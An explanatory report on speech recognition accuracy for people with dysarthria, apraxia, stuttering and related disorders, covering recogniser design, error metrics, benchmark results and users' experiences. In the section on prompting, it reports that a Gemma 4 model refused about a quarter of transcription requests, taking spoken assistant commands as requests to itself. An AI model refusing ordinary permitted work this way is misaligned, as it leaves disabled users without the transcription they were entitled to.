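# Speech recognition for people with speech disorders: unequal accuracy and the shortage of open clinical recordings

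## What are motor speech disorders, and how does speech recognition work?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded or live speech into text. Dictation programs, automatic captions and voice assistants all use such a system, called a recogniser. The best recognisers make few mistakes on clear speech from most adults, but many more when cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke, Down syndrome or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles) has changed the way a person talks. Some of these people also have trouble using a keyboard or touchscreen. Alsayegh and Masood (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* that voice may be their only practical way to operate a device. Part of the gap in accuracy exists because recognisers learn from recorded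 examples, and there are few collections of disordered speech, most of them in English and most not openly available.

### Dysarthria

A motor speech disorder impairs a person's ability to plan or carry out the movements of speech. In dysarthria, the muscles are weak, slow, stiff or poorly coordinated, so the movements are carried out badly and the sound is distorted. *Dysarthria in Adults*, a clinical guide from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), divides speech production into five subsystems, and dysarthria can disrupt any of them. Poor breath support shortens phrases and makes the voice quiet or causes it to fade. Problems in the larynx make the pitch flat or cause it to break, and make the voice breathy, harsh or strained. If the soft palate does not close properly, air escapes through the nose. Imprecise movements of the tongue, lips and jaw blur consonants and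 distort vowels. Dysarthria can also disrupt rate, stress and pausing.

When the tongue and jaw move less, vowels become less distinct, and the speech signal loses information. *Stroke-associated dysarthria* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on Mandarin speakers whose tongue and jaw movements had shrunk after a stroke. Their vowels varied more than those of healthy speakers and overlapped one another, and the overlap increased with the severity of the disorder.

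Clinicians identify types of dysarthria largely by listening, and infer from the speech which part of the nervous system is impaired. Upper motor neurons carry commands from the brain's cortex, and lower motor neurons relay them to the muscles. The cerebellum coordinates movement, while the basal ganglia help start it and control its size. The descriptions of speech below follow ASHA's *Distinguishing Perceptual Characteristics and Physiologic Findings by Dysarthria Type*.

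| Type | Site of damage | What a listener hears | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spastic | Upper motor neurons on both sides | Slow rate, strained or harsh voice, pitch breaks | Cerebral palsy |
| Flaccid | Lower motor neurons or the muscles they drive | Nasal, breathy voice; short phrases; speech that tires quickly and recovers with rest | Myasthenia gravis |
| Ataxic | Cerebellum | Distorted vowels, slurred syllables, equal stress on every syllable, swings in loudness | Cerebellar degeneration |
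| Hypokinetic | Basal ganglia | Flat pitch and loudness, fading volume, misplaced silences, normal or fast rate | Parkinson's disease |
| Hyperkinetic | Basal ganglia | Distorted vowels, sudden voice stoppages, tremor, swings in loudness | Huntington's disease |
| Unilateral upper motor neuron | Upper motor neurons on one side | Slow rate, imprecise articulation, strained and quieter voice | Stroke |
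| Mixed | More than one of these | Features of each component | ALS |

"Hypokinetic" refers to small movements, not slow speech, and some people with Parkinson's disease speak in rapid bursts. ALS damages both upper and lower motor neurons, so it usually makes the voice strained, nasal and breathy, according to SpeechTherapyPD's *Mixed Dysarthria*.

ASHA warns that the types in the table share so many features that clinicians may struggle to tell them apart. Cerebral palsy, for example, typically produces spastic or mixed dysarthria, but *Assessment and management of the communication difficulties of children with cerebral palsy*, a 2015 survey of British speech therapists, notes that low pitch, poor breath control and imprecise articulation also occur in children whose main symptom is involuntary movement. Speech researchers therefore often group speakers by etiology, the condition behind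 the disorder. The Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) recruits speakers this way. The University of Illinois runs the project with money from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and it records disordered speech and shares it under agreement.

The cause of a speech disorder only roughly predicts how a person sounds. In *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025), people with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the recorded hours, but the speakers included seven with extremely long runs of stuttering and others with spastic, very rapid or very slow speech.

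People with the same type of motor speech disorder can differ in how severe it is. *Screening speech disorders in progressive neurological diseases via long-term average spectrum* reports that all 20 people with Parkinson's disease in a Czech sample had hypokinetic dysarthria, which was mild in 13, moderate in seven and severe in none. Clinicians usually measure how a disorder affects listeners' understanding by intelligibility, the percentage of words that a listener identifies correctly. ASHA distinguishes this from comprehensibility, which also counts the help a listener gets from topic, gesture and facial expression. A speech recogniser that works from audio alone cannot use gestures or facial expressions.

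### Apraxia of speech and its neighbours

In apraxia of speech, the muscles may be perfectly strong, but the brain does not reliably plan the sequence of movements needed to say a word. The usual causes are stroke, head injury, tumours and degenerative disease. ASHA's *Acquired Apraxia of Speech* lists distorted or substituted sounds (a /d/ where the speaker meant a /t/), slow speech with pauses inside words, reduced variation in pitch and loudness, and equal stress on neighbouring syllables. A speaker may say "disaur" for "dinosaur", or visibly search for the right mouth position before making any sound. Someone who struggles to say a new sentence can still find it easy to count to ten. The errors are inconsistent, so the same person may say the same word differently on successive attempts. Dysarthric errors tend to be steadier, which gives software that adapts to one speaker more of a pattern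 to learn.

Three other conditions appear in some of the same studies. Aphasia is a language disorder that can make it hard to understand speech, find words or build sentences, even if the mouth moves normally. Stuttering interrupts the flow of speech with repeated sounds or syllables, prolonged sounds and blocks. Deaf people's speech can sound unusual because they have had little or no hearing to help them learn or monitor it, rather than because of damage to motor control.

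One person can have several of these disorders. People with Down syndrome often have both imprecise speech and a stutter. *The Association between Difficulties with Speech Fluency and Language Skills* reports that stuttering is more common in this group than among people with other intellectual disabilities.

### How common the disorders are

There is no firm count of people with motor speech disorders. Alsayegh and Masood cite an estimate of 170 people with dysarthria per 100,000, or about one in 600. For children, *Treatment approaches to Motor Speech Disorders* puts dysarthria and childhood apraxia at roughly one in 1,000 each, but says the population figures are uncertain.

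Rates within particular diseases are far higher, though the ranges are wide. ASHA estimates that dysarthria affects 44–88% of people with Parkinson's disease, 22–58% of those with acute stroke, and 26–62% of those with neuromuscular disease, a group that includes ALS. Some of the spread comes from when patients are assessed. In one study that Lin and colleagues summarise, 70 of 151 stroke patients had dysarthria according to a speech score taken on admission to hospital, and half of those 70 recovered completely within a week. Many of the remaining cases were mild. Among the 48 patients whom clinicians could assess fully, median intelligibility was 91%.

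The British survey found that about 35% of young people with cerebral palsy have dysarthria. *Factors influencing poor communication function in children with cerebral palsy* reports a similar range, 21–36%, and says that another 19–32% have no functional speech, so even a much better speech recogniser would be of little use to them.

The best figures for Down syndrome come from a comparison group in Baylis and Shriberg (2018), *Estimates of the Prevalence of Speech and Motor Speech Disorders in Youth*. Of 45 people aged 8 to 20, only one had normal speech for their age, and 42 still dropped sounds or replaced them with others. Their intelligibility averaged 81% and ranged from 50% to 99%.

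Apraxia is harder to count because it rarely occurs alone. ASHA knows of no large population study in adults. In one review of hospital charts, 12 of 107 patients with acute stroke had apraxia. All 12 had aphasia as well, and half of them also had dysarthria.

### From sound to text

A modern speech recogniser is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. It works in stages.

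1. **Audio to features.** A microphone signal usually arrives as 16,000 measurements a second, too many to handle conveniently. Software cuts it into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. For each frame it computes how much energy lies in each of 80 or more frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. The result is a log mel spectrogram. Three seconds of speech, or 48,000 measurements, become about 300 frames.
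2. **Encoder.** The first layers of the network look at a few frames at once. In OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used recogniser, that is about 40 milliseconds of sound, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as long enough to catch the closure of a consonant such as /p/. Such layers can also shorten the sequence, for instance by half. Later layers relate each moment to the rest of the recording, so that the encoder's output describes each sound in its context.
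3. **Decoder.** A second network writes the text one piece at a time, a piece being a letter, part of a word or a whole word. At each step it weighs the encoded sound together with the text it has already written.
4. **Text.** The decoder stops when it predicts an end marker, and the pieces join up into a transcript.

If X is the encoded audio and y₁ … yₘ are the pieces of text, the decoder scores a whole transcript as

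P(y₁ … yₘ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, X)

Every factor after the first depends on the earlier text as well as on the sound, so expectations about word order affect the output. After "how do you", for example, the network has learned to favour some words over others before it takes the next sound into account. This expectation hardly matters when the sound is clear, but it can decide the word when the sound is ambiguous, and the output may then be wrong even though it reads fluently.

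Other designs rely more on the encoder. Wav2vec 2.0, a model from Meta's researchers, produces a set of numbers about every 20 milliseconds, and a simple output layer can turn these directly into letters. In *Time vs. Layer*, Engert, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used such a model to predict clinical ratings of SAP recordings. Their results suggest that the model's early layers mainly hold acoustic detail, such as the harshness of a voice, and its late layers hold more information about language.

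### Pretraining, fine-tuning and personal models

Training usually starts with pretraining on a very large, general collection of speech. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text, of which 117,000 hours covered 96 languages other than English. Wav2vec 2.0 first learns from audio without transcripts. Developers hide stretches of the audio and train the network to identify what belongs there. The version that Engert and colleagues used was pretrained on more than 50,000 hours of speech in 53 languages before it was trained to transcribe English. Most of the speech used in pretraining is typical rather than disordered. Outsiders can't check how much disordered speech Whisper was trained on, because OpenAI released the model but not its training data.

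Fine-tuning continues a network's training on a smaller, more specific set of recordings. It adjusts the network's internal numbers to suit the new recordings, while keeping most of what the network has already learned. In the SAP challenge, a 2025 contest between research teams, entrants could fine-tune existing recognisers on about 290 hours of disordered speech from 369 people.

A fair test therefore needs speakers who are not in the training data. The challenge organisers made the test speaker-independent by putting each speaker in only one of the training, development and test sets. For the final scoring, they also dropped any test sentence whose wording appeared in the training set, so that a system could not score well by memorising it. The result estimates how well the recogniser will work for a new user.

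Developers adapt a personalised model to recordings of one person so that it works well for that person. Making the recordings can be tiring for a speaker with a motor disorder. Alsayegh and Masood argue that this is often impractical, and that clinics and assistive-technology services mostly use off-the-shelf recognisers without adapting them. Error rates for personalised models and off-the-shelf recognisers therefore describe different products, even when they come from the same speakers.

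### Counting errors

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recogniser's output with a human transcript, the reference, and counts the fewest changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. Because insertions count, WER can exceed 100%. The challenge capped it at 100% for each utterance so that a few very inaccurate outputs wouldn't dominate the average. It also scored each output against two references, one with the speaker's hesitations and self-corrections and one without, and kept the lower error. Scoring choices like these can change the reported WER even when the transcripts stay the same.

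For typical speech, Jurafsky and Martin list WERs from around 2023–24 of 1.4% for clearly read English audiobooks, 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers, and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. WER depends on both the recogniser and the recording situation, so a figure for disordered speech means little without a comparison on a similar task.

WER also gives every word equal weight. Zheng and colleagues give an example from the challenge in which the speaker said "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", which has one substitution in five words, for a WER of 20%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which replaces "do" with "to" and omits "you", for a WER of 40%. The second output has the higher WER, even though it is the only one that preserves the meaning of the question.

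The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. It suits languages such as Chinese, which do not put spaces between words, and it is usually lower than WER because a wrong word often has some of the right letters. In this example, the misleading first output still scores better than the second. The reference has 25 characters, counting spaces, and the first output needs three changes (12%) while the second needs five (20%).

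Meaning-based scores try to repair this. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects its context, then measures how closely the words of the output match those of the reference. It can thus treat "medication" as a near miss for "medicine" and "celebration" as a bad one, where WER would count one error either way. The challenge used a composite, SemScore:

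SemScore = 0.40 × entailment + 0.28 × BERTScore + 0.32 × phonetic similarity

Entailment is a language model's estimate of whether the output preserves the logical content of the reference. The phonetic part uses Soundex, a coding scheme that gives similar-sounding words similar codes. The developers set the weights by fitting the formula to six people's ratings of how well they could understand the speaker's meaning from a transcript. Higher scores are better, and "how do you feel exercise" gets 41.84% while "how to spell exercise" gets 90.36%.

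Almost a third of SemScore rewards words that sound right, so it doesn't measure meaning alone. It also reflects what a human reader could work out from a transcript, while a voice assistant that needs an exact command may fail on the same transcript. SemScore adds little when ranking whole systems. Across 29 challenge entries, its correlation with WER was −0.96, so the systems with fewer word errors nearly always preserved more meaning. Alsayegh and Masood found a similar pattern with BERTScore and with SeMaScore, a separate measure despite the similar name. The scores diverged mainly on badly garbled transcripts, some of which still conveyed part of what the speaker wanted.

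## How badly do current systems recognise disordered speech?

The best off-the-shelf recognisers now get only one or two words in a hundred wrong for English speakers with mild dysarthria who talk in full sentences, close to the 1.4% error rate of leading systems on clearly read audiobooks. For severe dysarthria, every service in the most comprehensive comparison of commercial services still has a word error rate above 50%. Recognisers also make far more errors on speakers with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome than on those with Parkinson's disease, and more on single words than on sentences. There are only scattered tests in languages other than English.

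### Eight commercial services on TORGO

Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial speech recognition services on TORGO, a public corpus of North American English that includes eight speakers with dysarthria, five of whom have cerebral palsy and three ALS. They submitted the recordings on 17 and 18 September 2025, using each service's default settings. Four services were conventional recognisers and four were multimodal language models, which accept audio as well as text and might in principle use the surrounding words to work out an unclear one.

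The researchers kept 732 of the 3,154 recordings. Most of those they dropped were utterances of one or two words. They took the severity groups from the corpus's own labels, which do not come from a standard clinical assessment. Each figure below is the average WER per utterance, capped at 100%.

| Service | Mild (2 speakers, 195 utterances) | Moderate (2 speakers, 253 utterances) | Severe (4 speakers, 284 utterances) |
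|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

Error rates have been higher still for severe dysarthria. *Co-designing the integration of voice-based conversational AI and web augmentation* reports that older cloud services from IBM, Google and Microsoft had error rates of 80–90% on TORGO's least intelligible speakers. The language models' wider knowledge did not help at this level of severity. GPT-4o had the lowest word error rate on mild speech but did worse than both AssemblyAI and Whisper on severe speech.

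Every service's transcripts of severely disordered speech contained more wrong words than missing and added ones. OpenAI's two language models also tended to leave words out, and what remained could read smoothly. GPT-4o transcribed "The misguided souls have lost their way" as "The soldiers have lost", which a reader who had not heard the speaker would have no reason to doubt.

### What the averages hide

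Averaged over all eight services, the WER was 49.3% for one of the severe speakers and 77.5% for another. The best service also varied from person to person. AssemblyAI had the lowest average WER on severe speech, but Whisper did better for one of the four severe speakers, with 49.0% against AssemblyAI's 56.1%. AssemblyAI's WER also differed between the two moderate speakers, at 10.5% for one and 27.5% for the other.

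Results for single utterances vary even more. The services transcribed about 10% of severe utterances perfectly, compared with 87% of mild ones, and scored the maximum 100% error on about 28% of severe utterances. With an average error of 60%, someone with severely disordered speech would therefore get a usable sentence now and then and quite often nothing usable, rather than reliably getting four words in ten.

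Counting each speaker equally, instead of each utterance, moved GPT-4o's severe result only from 60.1% to 60.7%. The cap on WER matters far more. Gemini 2.5 Flash once got stuck in a loop and wrote about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence, a WER of roughly 50,000%. Without the cap, that single output would add about 175 percentage points to the mean of a group of 284 utterances.

The table may overstate the services' accuracy. TORGO dates from 2012 and is publicly available, so its recordings or sentences may be in the services' training data, and outsiders cannot check whether they are. A model trained on them would do better on TORGO than on a new person with the same disorder. The mild group also has only two people.

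Dropping the short utterances probably helped as well. In *S-DiverSe*, López, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on a test portion of TORGO that mixed dysarthric and healthy speakers. The WER was 13.0% on utterances of several words and 39.7% on single words. Two other recognisers also did worse on single words, one of them with a WER of 79.5%. When someone says a single word, the decoder has no neighbouring words for context. Yet a person might say just "stop" or "yes" to a device.

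### A larger test, by condition and severity

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, of 25 systems, without further training, on 11,218 utterances from 437 speakers in the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP). Researchers must sign an agreement to get SAP data, so its recordings are less likely than TORGO's to have ended up in training data by accident. However, the project's sponsors had received 235,000 samples by the end of June 2024, according to IPM Newsroom's *U of I project aims to make voice technology more accessible*. If Google or Microsoft used them to train the models in this test, those models had no visible lead. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a WER of 15.8%, and Google's Gemma 4 models ranged from 30% to 41%.

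Qwen3-ASR, a small recogniser released in 2026, came first with 13.4%, just ahead of several much larger language models. Whisper large-v3 had 14.4%. The table compares these two with an older model, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained to transcribe audiobooks. Clinicians rated the recordings on features such as imprecise consonants and breathiness, from 1 (normal) to 7 (most severe). The severity levels are rounded averages of those ratings.

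| Group | Utterances | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 7,504 | 29.4% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| ALS | 1,594 | 48.6% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Down syndrome | 358 | 59.8% | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| Cerebral palsy | 1,762 | 68.8% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| Severity 1 | 2,519 | 29.1% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Severity 2 | 7,111 | 35.6% | 12.6% | 11.3% |
| Severity 3 | 1,436 | 71.2% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
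| Severity 4 | 142 | 77.5% | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| Severity 5 | 10 | 94.6% | 80.5% | 73.6% |

The overall error rate of 13.4% depends heavily on who is in the sample. Two thirds of the utterances come from people with Parkinson's disease, and 86% are at severity 1 or 2. If the four conditions counted equally, Qwen3-ASR's average would be about 20%. Errors rise most sharply between levels 2 and 3, well below the severe end of the scale. The sample has too few recordings at level 5 to show much about severely disordered speech, and none from people who have had a stroke.

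Severity predicts errors only loosely. Across single utterances, the correlation between the clinicians' average rating and Qwen3-ASR's WER was 0.42. It rose to 0.49 when Moure and colleagues used only the intelligibility rating, presumably because a harsh or flat voice can still be easy to understand.

Comparable figures do not appear to exist for the commercial systems of late 2026. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a November comparison of dictation systems, gives some idea of how they handle other speech. The lowest WER on English in quiet conditions was 3.9%, from a Gemini setting. Zoom's system and OpenAI's GPT-Live had nearly the same WER in those conditions, at 7.4% and 7.3%, but on whispered English Zoom's rose to 34.7% and GPT-Live's only to 8.8%. Parkinson's disease can make a voice breathy or almost whispered, so the newest systems may differ far more on such voices than on ordinary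 speech. The whispering results alone cannot establish this, since a healthy person who whispers still moves the tongue and lips normally.

### Can instructions help?

A multimodal language model accepts written instructions along with the audio, and different instructions are easy to try. Alsayegh and Masood compared no prompt with three versions of a request to transcribe the English speech word for word. The shortest asked only for a verbatim transcript. The second also warned that the speech might be slurred, slow or imprecise, and the third added an instruction not to guess at unclear words.

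On severe speech, the longest prompt cut GPT-4o's WER from 60.1% to 52.9%, and the other two prompts did almost as well. Any of the three cut GPT-4o Mini's WER from 66.0% to about 55%. All four speakers with severe dysarthria benefited. The prompts probably helped mainly by keeping the output in English, not by improving recognition of dysarthric speech. Without a prompt, GPT-4o transcribed 38 of the 284 severe utterances in another language. For example, "Usually minus several buttons" became the Welsh-looking "Lygau mae sawl bacyns." Asking for English reduced such outputs to 11 at most. Even then, GPT-4o only matched Whisper, which had no prompt.

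The Gemini models rarely switched language, and prompts did not consistently improve their accuracy. Prompts cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's error on mild speech from 7.6% to about 3.6%, but the longest prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's error on moderate speech from 22.5% to 27.1%.

Moure and colleagues gave ten models the speaker's diagnosis, with or without detailed clinical ratings. For nine of them, the word error rate barely changed or got worse. The exception, Audio Flamingo 3, had been describing the audio instead of transcribing it. Its error rate dropped from about 50% to 16% when it was given a plain instruction to transcribe, and adding the diagnosis brought no further improvement. In a further check on two models, another speaker's clinical profile worked no worse than the correct one, so the models were not using the profile's content.

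Extra text in the prompt could also make recognition worse. With a clinical prompt, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model refused about 24% of the utterances, up from 2.4%. It refused more than half of the commands meant for a digital assistant, because it took them as requests to itself and replied that it could not carry them out.

### Has typical speech pulled ahead?

*Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) claims that, between 2008 and 2023, the best error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and a factor of five for typical speech. The claim is less reliable than it sounds, but it is often used to sum up the history, and Zheng and colleagues repeat it in their account of the SAP challenge.

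For dysarthric speech, Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues followed the best published results on UA-Speech, a corpus of single words read by people with cerebral palsy. WER fell from 69.2% in the first result they list to 17.8% in the last, from 2023, a drop by a factor of 3.9, not three. For typical speech, they combined results on two corpora, Switchboard (telephone conversations) and LibriSpeech (audiobooks). They say that error rates on LibriSpeech are lower partly because its audio is far less noisy, so some of the fivefold fall for typical speech comes from an easier test. If the 2023 figures that an SAP researcher gave IPM Newsroom, 1.4% for typical speech and about 18% for dysarthric speech, come from these corpora, they have the same problem, because the first is for sentences from audiobooks and the second is for isolated words.

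The table of SAP results allows a cleaner comparison, because the old and new models transcribed the same recordings. From wav2vec 2.0 to Qwen3-ASR, the WER fell by a factor of four for Parkinson's disease and two for cerebral palsy. It fell by a factor of more than six at severity 1, where speech is close to typical, and 1.6 at severity 4. These results support the core of the claim, that recognisers have improved proportionally most on the speech they already recognised best, although two models can't represent fifteen years of research.

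Recognition of speakers with Parkinson's disease has improved enough to matter in daily use. The baseline recogniser in the first SAP release, in 2023, had a WER of 3.4% on typical speakers and 36.3% on speakers with Parkinson's disease. The best model in the 2026 test had a WER of 7.3% on speakers with Parkinson's disease. The recordings and scoring rules differ, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

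### Other languages

The best recent figures are for Spanish. López and colleagues collected 3.2 hours of YouTube recordings of 22 people with ALS, Parkinson's disease or the after-effects of a stroke. On these recordings, the commercial recogniser ElevenLabs Scribe v2 had a word error rate (WER) of 20.7%, and three openly available models had WERs between 33.6% and 40.4%. Voxtral-Mini, one of those three, has a WER of about 3% on standard Spanish.

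The disorder can't account for all of that difference. Some of the videos have background noise or music, and much of the error came from the models repeating words or phrases over and over when nobody had spoken them. Simple rules that López and colleagues wrote to delete these repetitions were enough to cut Voxtral-Mini's WER from 40.4% to 23.7% and Whisper's from 36.4% to 22.0%. The open models therefore recognised much more of the speech than their raw scores suggest. Stroke remained the hardest condition, with a WER of 31.7% even for Scribe, though the corpus has only about eleven minutes of it.

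For Italian, the published evidence is older. *EasyCall corpus* (2021) describes a test of two commercial recognisers, from Microsoft and IBM, on spoken commands. One had a WER of 61.9% on dysarthric speakers and 6.6% on healthy speakers who used the same vocabulary. The TORGO test lacks such a matched comparison. The other recogniser's WER exceeded 100% for most of the dysarthric speakers. Both systems have since changed, so these results are weak evidence of the error rates an Italian speaker would get today.

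### Stuttered and deaf speech

When someone stutters, it isn't always clear what a correct transcript is. A person who says "you're you're you're a bully" meant to say "you're a bully". Someone dictating a letter wants only the intended words, while a speech therapist may need the repetitions too. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) ran 11 openly available models on 3,430 recordings from interviews in English with people who stutter, and scored every output against both kinds of transcript.

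NVIDIA's Canary was best at recovering the intended words, with a WER of 13.9%, followed by Whisper large-v3 with 16.1%. Canary's WER rose to 22.0% when scored against everything the person actually said, including repetitions. Another NVIDIA model, which has no decoder that uses earlier words as context, came first on that measure with 17.2% but only fifth on intended words, with 27.4%. Decoders that use context tend to leave out repeated fragments, which the simpler design tends to transcribe. Neither behaviour is a defect in itself, but a paper that reports a single WER without saying which kind of transcript it was scored against can make the wrong model look best.

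Models were most accurate on drawn-out sounds and least accurate on repeated parts of words or runs of several syllables. When one person tried to say "I had therapy" but repeated "the" and "th", Canary transcribed it as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat". The test had no fluent speakers for comparison. Still, an error rate of 13.9% on unscripted interviews is a much smaller problem than people with severe dysarthria face.

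*EvolveCaptions* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that recognisers consistently do worse on deaf and hard-of-hearing people, whose rhythm and articulation can differ from the speech in the training data. The errors include invented phrases and missing function words. Recent error rates for off-the-shelf systems on deaf speakers are hard to find, which makes it difficult to compare the size of this gap with those for dysarthria or stuttering.

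### How people compare

Speech that is harder for people to understand is, broadly, also harder for recognisers. A WER of 50% is poor for a product, but a person might not have understood the words the recogniser got wrong either. *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns*, a review of research on voice assistants, reports a study by Gutz and colleagues that grouped speakers by intelligibility. The recogniser's success rate was 82% for speakers of normal intelligibility, 77% for mild impairment, 49% for moderate, 24% for severe and 3.9% for profound.

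A proper comparison would have people and current off-the-shelf recognisers transcribe the same recordings, and published examples are scarce.

A comparison between recognisers and human listeners would also have to specify which listeners. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a Czech speaker with dysarthria and a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe. Eight strangers transcribed 25 recordings with an average character error rate of 118%, so they got essentially nothing right. Four of the speaker's assistants, who hear the voice all the time, still averaged 71% when they had only the audio, and the best of them had an error rate of 42%. The study's main comparison used a personalised recogniser, so it does not show how an off-the-shelf system ranks against either group.

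*Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) reports that standard recognisers perform poorly on one German speaker, and that human listeners must concentrate hard to understand them. The speaker still prefers speech to other ways of communicating. In person, listeners can ask for a word to be repeated, and familiar listeners have learned the voice. An off-the-shelf recogniser given a single recording has neither advantage, like the Czech strangers.

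## What do recognition errors cost people with speech disorders?

Recognition errors make voice technology slower and harder to use for people with speech disorders, and some of them stop using it. The best evidence comes from surveys, interviews and diaries about assistants such as Alexa and Siri. Participants say assistants cut them off or misunderstand them, and they respond by repeating themselves, typing or giving up. Researchers also warn of harm in job interviews, health care and emergencies, but hardly anyone has measured it.

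| Setting | What goes wrong, or might | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and home assistants | Cut-offs, misunderstood commands, repeated attempts | User studies, and a measured test of cut-offs |
| Dictation | Wrong words and repeated sounds in the text | User survey and measured error rates; nothing on lost work |
| Live captions | Captions lose the speaker's meaning | Measured for three people |
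| Medical transcription | A symptom or instruction goes missing | Inference, plus one reported case of avoidance |
| Automated phone menus | The caller cannot reach the service | Inference |
| AI-run job interviews | The system cuts off or misreads an answer | Inference |
| Emergency calls | The device does not respond | Inference |

### Voice assistants at home and on the phone

Lea, Huang and colleagues at Apple, which makes Siri, surveyed 61 people in the United States who stutter (*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, 2023). Twenty-five said that voice assistants cut them off often or always. When asked what kept them from using assistants more, 36 of 59 respondents chose cut-offs and 34 chose poor understanding of their speech. About a third used an assistant daily, compared with an estimated 57% of the general population.

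The wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", can itself be an obstacle, because the user has to say that exact word before anything else. Wake words worked only sometimes, rarely or never for 25 of the 61 people.

*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey of 40 people who stutter, about 42% of whom used no voice-based AI tools. Those who did often described Siri and similar systems as not very accessible or not accessible at all. They repeatedly complained that assistants stopped listening during pauses and repetitions. Some non-users may have had no interest in voice tools, so recognition errors may not explain the whole 42%.

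People with Parkinson's disease report a more mixed experience. *Attitudes Toward the Use of Voice-Assisted Technologies Among People With Parkinson Disease* (Duffy, Synnott and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 290 people in the United Kingdom, 166 of whom used voice assistants or dictation. Of those users, 75 (45%) often, usually or always had to repeat themselves. This figure probably understates the problem for people with dysarthria, since only 108 of the 166 had noticed changes in their speech. Of those 108, ten said they had lost confidence in their speech since starting to use the technology, and 15 said they had gained confidence. Parkinson's usually gets worse over time, so the technology may not have caused the loss.

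*An Interaction Framework for Designing Systems for Virtual Home Assistants* (Jaddoh, Loizides and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 adults with dysarthria, most of whom described bad experiences with voice interfaces. One preferred to type because "nine times out of 10 you get the wrong answer". Another could no longer turn off an alarm clock by voice. Some people with severe dysarthria typed a command into a phone, which then spoke it to the assistant in a synthetic voice. This took extra steps and could still fail if the synthetic voice mispronounced a word.

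### How one command fails

Suppose someone who stutters wants to say "turn off the lights in the kitchen" but blocks after "lights". During a block, the speaker knows the next word but cannot get it out, and may make no sound. Voice assistants detect the end of a command partly by the length of the silence, and "turn off the lights" is already a complete command. The standard Apple system that Lea and colleagues tested typically stopped listening about half a second after a person finished speaking. A longer block could therefore cut the command short, and the assistant might turn off every light in the house.

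After a recognition error, the user has to start again, beginning with the wake word. For *Exploring Smart Speaker User Experience for People Who Stammer* (2022), Bleakley, Rough and colleagues gave Google smart speakers to 11 people, who kept diaries about using them for three weeks. Participants often couldn't tell what had gone wrong. One made the same request three times, with what seemed like the same fluency each time, and never learned why it had failed. The participants tended to blame their own speech rather than the device.

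Having to repeat a command added pressure, which made some participants stutter more, even on words they usually said without trouble. Several stuttered more when they were tired. Participants tried speaking more slowly, taking deep breaths, choosing easier words, raising their voices or moving closer to the speaker. Some persisted until the command worked, while others abandoned it and used only commands they knew they could say. One participant called giving up after repeated failures "debilitating".

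The study did not record audio, so it can't show whether second attempts really were less clear, or how many attempts people made before they stopped. Dysarthria can lead to the same kind of failure for other reasons. *Interacting with Smart Virtual Assistants for Individuals with Dysarthria* (Jaddoh, Loizides and colleagues, 2024) notes that people with dysarthria often tire quickly and may breathe between syllables, and that assistants may time out before the person finishes speaking.

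The problem persists in newer assistants. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes limits on turn-taking in voice agents built on recent language models. It also cites work on dementia in which an assistant often started talking during short mid-sentence pauses.

### Dictation at work and captions in meetings

Cut-offs are less common in dictation, because the user usually presses a button to start and stop. But wrong words matter more, because every error stays in the message, whereas an assistant can sometimes take the right action despite a faulty transcript. When Lea and colleagues tested recordings from 22 people with severe stutters, the average word error rate was 49%, but the assistant misidentified what the person wanted in only 18% of commands.

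Of the 45 survey participants who had used dictation, 22 often or always revised or restated what they had said. One said that filler words and repetitions made their dictated text messages so hard to follow that they had to type instead. Nearly all used dictation for texting and only 11 for email, so the survey shows little about its use at work. It also did not measure lost working time or income.

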